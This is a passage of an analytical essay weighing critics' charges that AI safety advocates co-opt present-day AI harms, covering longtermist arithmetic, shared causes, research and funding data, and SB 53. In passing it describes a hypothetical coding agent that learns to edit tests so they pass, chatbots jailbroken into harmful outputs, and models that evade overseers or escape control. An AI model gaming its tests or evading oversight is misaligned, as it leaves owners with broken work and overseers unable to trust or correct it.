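The two set out the argument in a paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* lists in full as "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. Their argument begins with early eugenicists, who tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Some of them developed the transhumanist idea that humanity might transcend itself. Later transhumanists replaced selective breeding with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Gebru says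 she was surprised by how direct the link to AGI was. She read a 2007 book on AGI co-edited by the researcher Ben Goertzel, and then his cosmist manifesto, and concluded that he wanted AGI in order to create beings who would no longer be human.

Gebru and Torres argue from this history that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The movement's systems therefore harm marginalised groups and centralise power, they say, while its members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, for which it is possible to write safety protocols.

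The last part of their conclusion resembles the co-option charge because it accuses people of using a good cause as cover. But the cause here is safety rather than the fight against bias, and the accused are people who build AGI, whereas an activist who wants to ban AGI has no system to be accountable for.

Torres argues that the "doomers" who want to stop AI development have the same posthuman utopia in mind as the people who want to race ahead, and that the two groups differ only about how likely AGI is to kill everybody before it arrives. If an existential catastrophe is whatever prevents Bostrom's version of that utopia, Torres reasons, then an "aligned" superintelligence originally meant one that would deliver it. Ordinary human beings would have no lasting place in such a utopia, so Torres calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist".

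This account may fit some founders, but it poorly describes what people in AI safety now want. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything. If it covers both the executive who is building AGI and the campaigner who wants governments to forbid it, it doesn't help predict which policy a person will support. Safety advocates also attack the vision that Torres attributes to them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI. In the same magazine, Hendrycks, whose Center published the extinction statement, warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

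Torres would have to show that the campaigners themselves accept the posthuman goal, and can't do that from the history of the idea. A parent can sign a petition because she is afraid for her children without endorsing the re-engineering of the universe.

### The arithmetic of future lives

The critics' most serious argument concerns priorities. Gebru first heard the reasoning she objects to more than ten years before the Truthdig event, from someone who had been to an effective altruism conference. This person argued that even if there is only a minute chance that we create a superintelligence, and a minute chance that it would want to wipe us out, preventing this is the most important thing anyone can do, because so many people will live in the future. Gebru thought the argument was ridiculous.

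Bostrom worked out a version of this in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Assume that Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time, each of whom lives for a century. The number of future lives is then:

1 billion years × 1 billion people ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

That is ten million billion. Next, suppose that some action lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in 100 million:

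10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A reduction in risk too small for anyone to notice has the same expected value as saving 100 million people. Bostrom considered 10¹⁶ future lives a conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and possible digital minds.

A campaign that persuaded every American hospital to replace the kind of software that Obermeyer studied might save, say, 1,000 lives. Work on extinction would match that, on Bostrom's figures, if it lowered the risk by one chance in ten trillion. Nobody could tell such a change from no change or from a slight increase. The comparison also counts only lives saved, so it leaves out a person whom a biased program has refused a loan.

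Loi and colleagues object that this reasoning treats two kinds of probability as one. We can learn the odds of a coin by tossing it many times, but a probability for the arrival of AGI comes from expert opinion about something that has never happened. They also object to which dangers are counted. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, which could leave governments unable to cooperate and humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as a rogue AI, and say longtermists pay it far less attention. Their deepest objection is that the calculation leaves no room for rights. Someone who believes that nobody may discriminate against a job applicant, however much good it does elsewhere, can't express that belief as a number of lives.

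A longtermist could accept their correction about democracy. If discrimination raised the risk of extinction by even one chance in 100 million, Bostrom's figures would make reducing discrimination worth 100 million lives too. But discrimination would then matter for its effect on the distant future and hardly at all for its effect on the people who suffer it, which is not the conclusion AlgorithmWatch wants.

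The same reasoning would give a safety advocate a motive for co-option. Suppose a paragraph on biased lending in a speech helps to pass a law that lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million. On Bostrom's figures, the paragraph is worth 100 million lives, and time spent fixing the lending software is worth almost nothing by comparison. A strict believer in the arithmetic would write the paragraph and leave the software alone, but a critic who wants to use this argument against a real advocate must first show that she reasons this way.

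### Danger within years

Many safety advocates don't reason this way, because they think the danger is close. An AI researcher who signed public warnings in 2023 told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that mass unemployment, the disempowerment of humanity and potentially the end of the species could come "very soon". If so, the victims would be people who are alive now, and advocates can make their case without appealing to future generations. A 1% risk of killing all of the about eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is more than the number of people who die from all causes in a year.

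Some experts would put the figure much higher. Alexander reports that Hinton has given a chance of between 10% and 50% that AI will destroy humanity, and Kokotajlo about 80%. Even a 10% chance implies 800 million expected deaths.

Counting only the living changes the argument more than it may seem to, because a tiny reduction in risk no longer outweighs everything else.

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting 10¹⁶ future people | Expected lives saved, counting 8 billion people alive now |
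|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 100 trillion | 80 million |
| One chance in 10,000 | 1 trillion | 800,000 |
| One chance in 100 million | 100 million | 80 |

The last row is the case that Gebru found ridiculous. A one-in-100-million reduction in the risk is worth more than almost anything else a person could do if Bostrom's future people are counted, but only 80 lives if they are not. In that case, an advocate would do more good by working on the hospital campaign that saves 1,000. An advocate who counts only the living must therefore believe that her work makes a real difference to the risk, and a critic can reasonably ask her how.

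This is a good reply to the complaint that AI safety sacrifices living people to imaginary ones, but it does much less to answer the objection to how advocates rank priorities. Nothing that biased software, badly paid data work or misinformation has done so far comes near 80 million deaths, so an advocate who accepts the 1% risk and thinks she can remove a fair part of it will still put extinction first. She also still has a motive for co-option, because someone who believes that millions of lives depend on a law has a strong reason to mention whatever harm will persuade a legislator to vote for it, whether or not she has ever thought about the distant future.

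The reply also doesn't address AlgorithmWatch's complaint about probability, since the 1% is as much an opinion as any other forecast about AGI. But declining to name a number doesn't avoid the problem. A government that does nothing about the risk has in practice judged it to be small or beyond its power to reduce, which is also an opinion.

The remaining dispute is mostly a factual one about AI. Hanna and Bender call all-powerful rogue machines a "fantasy", and Gebru told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist". If they are right and the chance that AI kills everyone is, say, one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is eight, and present-day harms should come first on almost any view of ethics.

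AlgorithmWatch can't take this way out as easily, because it says it takes long-term risks seriously. It has to rely on its argument that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh the violation of someone's basic rights. That is a good reason not to exploit data labellers while making AI safer. It is less useful for deciding how a charity should divide its budget, because eight billion people have a right to life, and a group that spends its whole year lobbying for a halt to AI training has not violated the rights of a man the police arrested by mistake.

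## Are present-day harms and catastrophic risk one problem or two?

Ranking harms by expected deaths assumes that effort spent on one kind of harm is unavailable for the other. Many safety advocates disagree, arguing that biased software today and an uncontrollable system tomorrow have the same causes. On this view, a speaker who cites a wrongful arrest to argue for controls on advanced AI is offering evidence, not co-opting the harm. Advocates variously blame flawed objectives, unaccountable companies, or damage that builds up until society can't recover, and each explanation covers only some present-day harms.

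### Systems that pursue the wrong target

AI developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train a system on something measurable that usually goes along with it, and the system becomes good at the measurable thing. Scott Alexander argued in December 2022 that this problem affects everybody. ChatGPT was two weeks old, and users had already got it to explain how to cook methamphetamine and to produce racist slurs. Häggström quotes with approval Alexander's conclusion that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them belong on the same side, because "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini similarly argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training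 text contained both.

Two invented cases show how far the similarity goes. Suppose a firm wants software that picks good engineers. It has no direct measure of a good engineer, but it knows which past applicants its managers hired. Those managers hired 20% of the well-qualified men and 10% of the equally qualified women. A model that predicts their decisions accurately will rate those women half as likely to be hired as the men. Deleting applicants' sex from the records doesn't solve the problem, because the model can infer it from details such as a women's college or a women's football team.

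The same firm uses an AI agent to repair its software and trains the agent by rewarding it for every automated test the software passes. An honest repair gets 95 of 100 tests to pass. If the agent edits the tests instead, all 100 pass, but the software is as broken as before. Training favours whatever earns more reward, so the agent learns to edit the tests.

In both cases the firm gets what it measured. More powerful training would make things worse, since the hiring model would copy the managers more faithfully and the agent would find shortcuts more often. The fixes are also alike. The firm could train its hiring model on a work sample that examiners mark without seeing names, and it could score the agent on tests that the agent can't edit. The hospital software that passed over Black patients is a real example of both the fault and the fix. When Obermeyer and his colleagues retrained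 it to predict health as well as cost, most of the bias disappeared.

The agent's cheating harms the firm that owns it, so the firm will pay to stop the cheating. But a firm with plenty of good male candidates may never notice that its hiring model is cheating female applicants. An auditor also knows to look for discrimination, because the managers discriminated before the software existed, whereas nobody at the firm had thought of editing the tests.

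Critics in AI ethics reply that many present-day harms are about power, and about whose labour and data companies use. The software that sets unsustainably low wages for gig workers does what the platform wants. The voice-cloning tool behind the fake Biden call worked as its user intended. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues worry in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that facial recognition can be used to track people and limit their basic freedoms. Correcting such a system's errors on darker faces would make it fairer, but it would also track more people. A company's decision about what to pay data labellers involves no machine objective.

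Correcting a model's objective can make labour harms worse, because it often requires people to judge the model's output or label its training text, as Kenyan labellers did for OpenAI's filter. A safety advocate can fairly say that bias and accidental falsehoods have something in common with an agent that games its reward, but not that deliberate deception or low pay does.

### Companies that answer to nobody

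Blaming the companies comes closer to what the critics believe. A company rushing to release a product has the same reason to skip a test for bias as a test for loss of control, since either could delay the release. Häggström sees AI ethics and AI safety as natural allies against accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who think the greater danger is that caution and regulation will delay AI's benefits. He also admits that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and kept racing. Either camp could accept the objection in the standfirst of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, which asks why we give "ruthless private companies" such power over the human future.

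The AI race may already be harming people. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that fear of falling behind China is pushing governments to adopt AI for military use before anyone has shown that it works. They cite the Israeli military's use of general-purpose AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza and to help pick targets, even though such models are known to be poor at Arabic.

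Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute also count AI safety organisations among those who promote the AI race. This is fair to people who warn about superintelligence while urging America to build it first, but not to the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter asked every lab to stop.

Competition can't be the whole explanation. A monopolist in no hurry could still pay its labellers badly, and a careful laboratory without rivals could still lose control of a system if nobody knew how to control it. A lack of accountability explains the bad pay better than the race does. An advocate who relies on this argument should therefore want less power for all AI companies, including those she thinks are careful. AlgorithmWatch complains that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes it look more urgent than corporate accountability or democratic governance. An advocate who asks for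 tight control of a few trusted laboratories, but doesn't say whom they should answer to, gives that complaint some support.

### Damage that builds up

Present-day harms might also lead to catastrophe directly. Most writing about existential risk imagines a sudden event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control, and the philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive kind and contrasts it with an accumulative kind, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar because each emission of greenhouse gas is minor, but their combined effect may be irreversible.

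The argument draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to connected parts and grows. A failed power station, for example, shifts its load to its neighbours, which may then fail too. Past a threshold, a small further disturbance can change the whole system abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everybody, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation hamper every attempt to restore order. Countries busy with their own emergencies can't coordinate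 a response, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

Misinformation matters in the scenario because a public that trusted its institutions might have got through the blackout. An advocate who believes the scenario can therefore cite misinformation as part of her own subject. Bias matters less, because the blackout and the wars could happen in much the same way without the discriminatory profiling that makes society more unequal. The scenario leaves out data labellers, and Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications. Safety researchers would already count the attack on the power grids as a catastrophic risk.

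One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, and leaves the simulations to future work. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think this path less plausible than the decisive one, but that does not show that it is likely.

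### One field for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the two communities to work together whether or not present harms lead to catastrophe. They would define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from developing and deploying AI systems. They judge a definition by whether it explains why the existing work belongs together and whether using it would reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against a definition of AI safety limited to future catastrophes. They say that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods also apply to ordinary failures. Under the narrow definition, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that added a claim about future systems would be doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think the narrow definition would shut experts on present harms out of policy debates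 and set priorities before anyone had asked how much harm each project might prevent. They recommend that researchers on both kinds of harm publish in the same places, and that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Someone who fears extinction may worry that this definition would reduce support for work on preventing it. The two philosophers reply that such work would compete on its merits, and they suspect it wouldn't come out ahead. An advocate who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could agree that work should compete on its merits and expect the opposite result. The definition therefore doesn't settle which work should take priority. It also doesn't show that the harms share a cause, since a hospital can treat both burns and influenza even though their causes differ.

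Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account covers labour better than the argument about flawed objectives does, because it would let a safety evaluation include harm to data workers. But it leaves out much work on some of the subjects the critics care about most: power and legitimacy, justice for people whom AI has harmed, and helping people to challenge a decision. It excludes this work because the work's main aim is not to reduce harm.

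### Which remedies help whom

A campaigner can test whether the two kinds of harm are one problem by looking at what would reduce them.

| Remedy | What it does about present-day harms | What it does about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Can expose a biased hiring model | Can expose dangerous abilities or weak safeguards |
| Liability | Lets victims claim compensation | Makes carelessness expensive before a disaster |
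| Incident reporting | Brings wrongful arrests and refusals to light | Brings near misses to light |
| Recourse | Lets people challenge a decision | Almost nothing |
| Labour standards for data workers | Improve pay and limit exposure to disturbing material | Almost nothing |
| Loss-of-control tests | Almost nothing | Show whether a model evades its overseers |

Audits, liability and incident reporting help with both kinds of harm only if legislators design them to. A law that requires companies to report only incidents with mass casualties would not cover a wrongful arrest. No one could collect damages after extinction, so liability reduces that risk only by making companies more careful about accidents they would survive.

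Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that nobody certifies vehicles in general. By the same logic, testing whether a general-purpose model deceives its developers won't show how a hospital's version of it ranks patients. The hospital needs its own audit, and an advocate who says that "audits" would help the patients should ask for that one too.

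If an algorithm refuses someone a loan, recourse means they can find out what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income, and can contest it. Recourse would do nothing to keep a superintelligent system under control, and testing whether a model resists shutdown would do nothing for the borrower.

Some remedies for one kind of harm get in the way of remedies for the other. Richards and colleagues think giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms. They accept that limits on the public release of AI models make sense if the aim is to prevent a runaway system, but warn that such limits could hamper efforts to make AI transparent or to break up monopolies. Work on known harms can also impair efforts to prevent a catastrophe, although they think it doesn't. A rule that forced companies to publish their models for transparency would also give them to anyone who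 wanted to remove the safeguards.

Kasirzadeh proposes central control to address the risk of sudden catastrophe, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and, for accumulating damage, watchdogs in each sector that share their findings as financial regulators do. This division is sensible, and in making it Kasirzadeh concedes that one remedy won't work for both.

The shared-causes reply therefore works best when a badly designed system refuses someone a job, a loan or treatment, or when a chatbot misleads someone by accident. Audits and liability could help these people, and the faults that hurt them resemble those that safety researchers fear. The reply works less well for the targets of deliberate deception, although liability might help them too. It fails for data labellers, whose problem is their pay and the material companies make them read.

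The reply also depends on what the advocate asks for. Brake, the invented group that wanted only a ban on training larger models, could still cite the hospital software as evidence that developers overlook serious faults. That would be a real argument, so it would weaken the accusation that Brake mentions the patients merely to gain standing. But the ban would do nothing for the patients, so Brake could still fairly be accused of inaction. An advocate who campaigns for the shared remedies can answer that accusation better.

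### The quarrel over the word "safety"

Several groups say others have spoiled the word "safety", which may be a sign that present-day harms and catastrophic risk are not plainly one problem. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of co-opting engineering vocabulary, which is a different charge from exploiting the victims of biased software.

In safety engineering, a system is safe if it is free from intolerable risk, so someone must first decide which risks are tolerable. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers in a democracy should calculate risks and let others decide which to accept. A "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets its limit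 in a particular setting. The strictest standard in common use allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies use the term "safety" but have abandoned the discipline of safety engineering. The companies promise, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as a catastrophe or how small the chance must be. Companies thus choose how much danger the public will bear. This is a strong criticism, and it should trouble safety advocates as much as anyone, since they have the most to lose if a company's safety case is hollow. It is less convincing as an account of what AI safety should be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that an engineering definition would exclude theoretical work on whether capable machines tend to seek power, and that traditional safety engineering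 has never dealt with anything like an autonomous agent.

The older meaning of "safety" doesn't favour AI ethics either. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineers' concern with harm to health, property and the environment, and argue that "safety" in AI has since spread to cover systemic injustice and existential risk. By the engineers' standard, the hospital software was a safety problem because it affected patients' health, and a biased loan decision was not. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the expansion is good.

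Safety advocates also complain that "safety" has come to mean content moderation, such as stopping a chatbot from being rude. Yudkowsky has promoted the deliberately clumsy name "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, and MIRI (2023), the research institute he co-founded, used it in a post on its website.

AI safety advocates may have invited the charge of co-option. David Krueger, a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, writes in *Alignment and Safety Part One* that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their cause respectable by broadening it to include problems such as self-driving car crashes. The effort succeeded to the point that many who now call themselves AI safety researchers don't work on extinction, and those focused on extinction began to say "AI existential safety" to distinguish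 themselves. Krueger adds that the Trump administration and technology interests have since tied "safety" to "wokeness" to dismiss the whole subject, which led some to rebrand their work as "AI security".

His account matters to the co-option charge because he is an insider describing a community that took up other people's concerns to gain standing. It is one man's reading of his colleagues' motives, and the borrowed concern was car crashes, not racial bias. But it shows that the tactic the critics suspect would have been familiar to people in the field.

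Companies can exploit both narrow and broad definitions of "safety". If safety means only preventing catastrophe, Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn, a developer can talk about safety while resisting rules that would help people now. If it means everything, a developer can block some slurs and claim to have made its model safe. One person quoted by Semafor suggested naming the specific problem instead: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

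## Do safety advocates give present-day harms little priority?

Safety advocates mostly leave the work on present-day harms to AI ethics researchers, even when they agree with them about causes and remedies. The AI safety community puts a small part of its research, money and lobbying into these harms. It does some real work on misinformation, mentions bias more than it works on it, and does almost nothing about the exploitation of data labellers. That alone doesn't prove co-option, because a group may ignore a harm it has never claimed to care about.

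### What safety researchers study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who warned of "superficial co-optation", also collected the most useful evidence on research. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers, the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025. Since safety has no conference of its own, they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations include OpenAI, Meta and Google Research as well as the Center for AI Safety.

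They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, so a passing citation gets a 2 and a paper about the relationship between the fields gets a 4. Integration is how far a paper combines the concerns of both fields in one argument. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
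|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Of all the papers, 95.4% are disengaged. This is less damning than it sounds, because someone who proposes a better fairness metric, or a safer way for a robot to explore a room, has no particular reason to discuss the other field. Confrontational papers try to discredit the other field, and one calls loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns". Bridging papers look for shared problems while acknowledging disagreement.

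Coexistence is the mode closest to the charge of co-opting. A coexistence paper covers topics from both safety and ethics but keeps them separate, and acknowledges the other field only rhetorically. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the example of a paper that combines robustness, fairness and causality in a single measure but discusses ethical concerns only in its motivation. About 48 safety papers fall into this mode, compared with 24 ethics papers, a statistically significant difference.

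Most of that gap arises because safety researchers mention ethics more often than ethics researchers mention safety. About 40% of safety papers refer to AI ethics, while 25% of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Among these papers, 6.7% of the safety papers and 5.5% of the ethics papers are classed as coexistence, a difference that could be due to chance. So the study gives little reason to think that safety researchers who bring up ethics are more likely to stop at a mention than ethics researchers who bring up safety. The two groups clearly differ in hostility, since 5.5% of the ethics papers that mention safety confront it, while only 0.9% of the safety papers that mention ethics do the same.

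Roughly 600 safety papers, 34% of the total, mention AI ethics only in passing and count as disengaged. A critic might be more interested in these, but 21% of ethics papers mention safety in the same way, and a line in a related-work section gains its author very little. A citation is co-option only if it gives the author some standing, and neither scale measures that.

### The finding on discrimination

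The result closest to the charge concerns the papers' subjects. Among disengaged papers, 35% deal with discrimination, exclusion or toxic language as a risk, and 30% work on fairness remedies, such as ways to measure and reduce unfair outcomes. In the other three modes, 42–50% deal with the risk and 18–25% work on remedies. In coexistence, for example, 30 of the 72 papers raise discrimination as a risk and 13 work on fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh take this to suggest that authors who discuss the other field often name discrimination as a danger but less often develop fairness methods.

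This looks like the charge in numerical form, but it is weak evidence, for several reasons.

The figures combine papers from AI ethics and AI safety, so an ethics paper that attacks AI safety for ignoring racism counts the same as a safety paper that mentions racism in passing. Confrontational papers raise discrimination more often than any other kind, and ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32.

The comparison group also contains most of the fairness specialists. A paper presenting a new fairness metric at FAccT will probably never mention AI safety, so it is counted as disengaged and raises that group's share of fairness work. Papers that discuss the other field contain less technical work of almost every kind. None of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones deals with robustness against attack, an AI safety subject, although 20% of disengaged papers do. Transparency follows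 the same pattern as fairness. People who write about the relationship between the two fields mostly write about values and governance, and they leave out safety engineering as readily as fairness engineering.

The differences are also not statistically significant after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for the number of comparisons they made. The correction guards against the few large gaps that comparing dozens of categories will produce by chance. The gap points the same way in all three modes, which is suggestive but not much more.

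The study's coding also has weaknesses. One of the two researchers assigned the risks and remedies from titles and abstracts alone, with no independent check, and would have missed fairness work that an author left out of the abstract. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the engagement and integration scores. The researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was at first only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they reread the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the final figures somewhat overstate how well the model matched their independent judgment.

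Nobody measured motives, and an abstract that mentions discrimination doesn't show whether its author cares about it, was trying to please a reviewer, or copied the opening of another paper.

### Bias, labour and misinformation in the papers

A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the full texts of the 163 papers outside disengagement and recorded the risks central to each. The results differed among the three harms.

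| Harm | Coexistence (72 papers) | Confrontation (32 papers) | Bridging (59 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | 25 (35%) | 9 (28%) | 16 (27%) |
| Labour exploitation | 0 | 5 (16%) | 1 (2%) |
| Misinformation | 4 (6%) | 3 (9%) | 8 (14%) |

Of the three harms, only bias comes up in more than a few coexistence papers, so it is the only one that gives much basis for suspecting rhetorical use. Misinformation appears most often in bridging papers, which are meant to connect the two fields' concerns, although the numbers are tiny.

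None of the coexistence papers discusses labour exploitation. Five of the six papers that do are confrontational, and most confrontational papers come from ethics researchers. Critics can't fairly say that AI safety research co-opts the suffering of data labellers, because it hardly ever mentions them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sort the risks discussed in safety papers into 56 categories, none of which concerns discrimination or the treatment of workers. The categories closest to misinformation are false statements by models (48 papers) and malicious deepfakes (six). Safety papers could also receive categories from the ethics list, but neither bias nor labour is among the seven overlapping risks the researchers highlight, which include poor explanations, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

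AI ethics research is also unbalanced. In the same classification, 843 papers deal with bias in automated decisions and 16 with the abuse of crowdworkers and other data workers, although 59 study labour conditions as part of a remedy. The critics are right that the exploitation of data workers is neglected, but AI ethics conferences also neglect it, though to a lesser degree.

One sign of change is that the wording of safety papers has moved closer each year to that of the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that this may only be because researchers in both fields now use AI tools that make everyone's prose alike.

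This evidence is about researchers, while the charge is about advocates. Many people who wrote papers in the safety collection have never lobbied a legislator. The collection includes an engineer at Meta who makes a robot's training more reliable, but not the forums where safety advocates argue with one another. The study is good evidence that the field spends little time on bias and labour, but much weaker evidence about whether the people who mention bias in public are sincere.

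### Where the money goes

Philanthropists give far more to AI safety than to work on present-day harms. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the grant-maker committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

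None of the grants the grant-maker highlights is for work on bias, data labour or misinformation. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, partly for work on AI control, which means keeping a model safe to use even if it works against its developers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million to start an institute that will draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

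Other safety funders are growing too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that describes many of its figures as best guesses, expects Longview Philanthropy to move about $350 million in 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. Its estimates for the year total nearly $1.8 billion, with some money counted twice. A few of these funders have priorities beyond preventing catastrophe. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers AI's effects on young people, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic also funds "reason & democracy". Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, includes liability laws and labelling requirements among his priorities, both of which could help people deceived by fake recordings.

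On the other side, the largest commitment is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, Mozilla and MacArthur. The coalition has promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its first pooled grants, made in May 2026, came to $8 million, with another $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Members also give directly, as in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. In Europe, 17 partners fund the European AI & Society Fund, which supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 2025. More than half of its grantees work on social and environmental justice, and their work includes lawsuits and exposing harm to marginalised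 communities, according to the fund's *Annual report 2025*.

In one month, a single safety funder committed about 70% of what ten foundations have promised over five years. The comparison understates the imbalance in one way, because not all of Humanity AI's money is for harms like bias. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* lists five priorities (democracy, education, artists, work and personal security), and a member need fund only one of them, so a foundation that paid for AI lessons in schools would qualify. The comparison overstates the imbalance in another way, because ethics researchers hold university posts more often than safety researchers do, and public money and tuition fees that foundation announcements don't include pay for much of their work.

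Of the three harms, labour most clearly matches one of Humanity AI's five funding priorities, which is work. But a programme on work may be about people who lose jobs to AI rather than the people who label its data. Misinformation fits under democracy, another of the priorities, and none of the five is specifically about bias.

Coefficient Giving spends some money on how AI affects poor people now. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for research, policy and other work to ensure that AI improves health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. That is 1–3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. A study of the mental health of Kenyan labellers might fit the call.

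The funder does care about people alive today. *EA Funds Is Launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient has raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator focused on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. So it plans to spend about as much on the world's poorest people as on AI safety. But it doesn't spend much on harms that AI causes to people alive today.

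Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that its staff try to spend so that an extra dollar does about the same amount of good in each of its funds, and that they move money when it doesn't. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, spent most of his career there on global health and wellbeing, and writes that he at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. Under Coefficient's method, a grant for fairer lending software has to do more good per dollar than both malaria prevention and alignment research, and Coefficient's choices imply that its staff rarely think it would. People can reach that view without accepting longtermist calculations, and a critic who rejects the view should dispute the estimates of how much good each grant would do.

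Coefficient's low spending on bias is also not evidence of co-option. In its announcement, it bases its case on the approach of powerful AI and never mentions discrimination, data workers or misinformation, so its spending matches its stated reasons. A campaign group that does cite those harms faces a harder test. The Future of Life Institute opened its April 2023 brief for lawmakers with misinformation and discrimination, so the relevant figure is the share of its budget and staff time that went to reducing them.

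### What the laws cover

Laws show advocates' priorities better than research papers do, because a bill's sponsors have to decide which harms it will cover. The clearest case is California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The analysis also lists support from civil society, labour and AI safety groups, and from Anthropic.

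The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the biggest developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk" and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The rules apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with revenues above $500 million.

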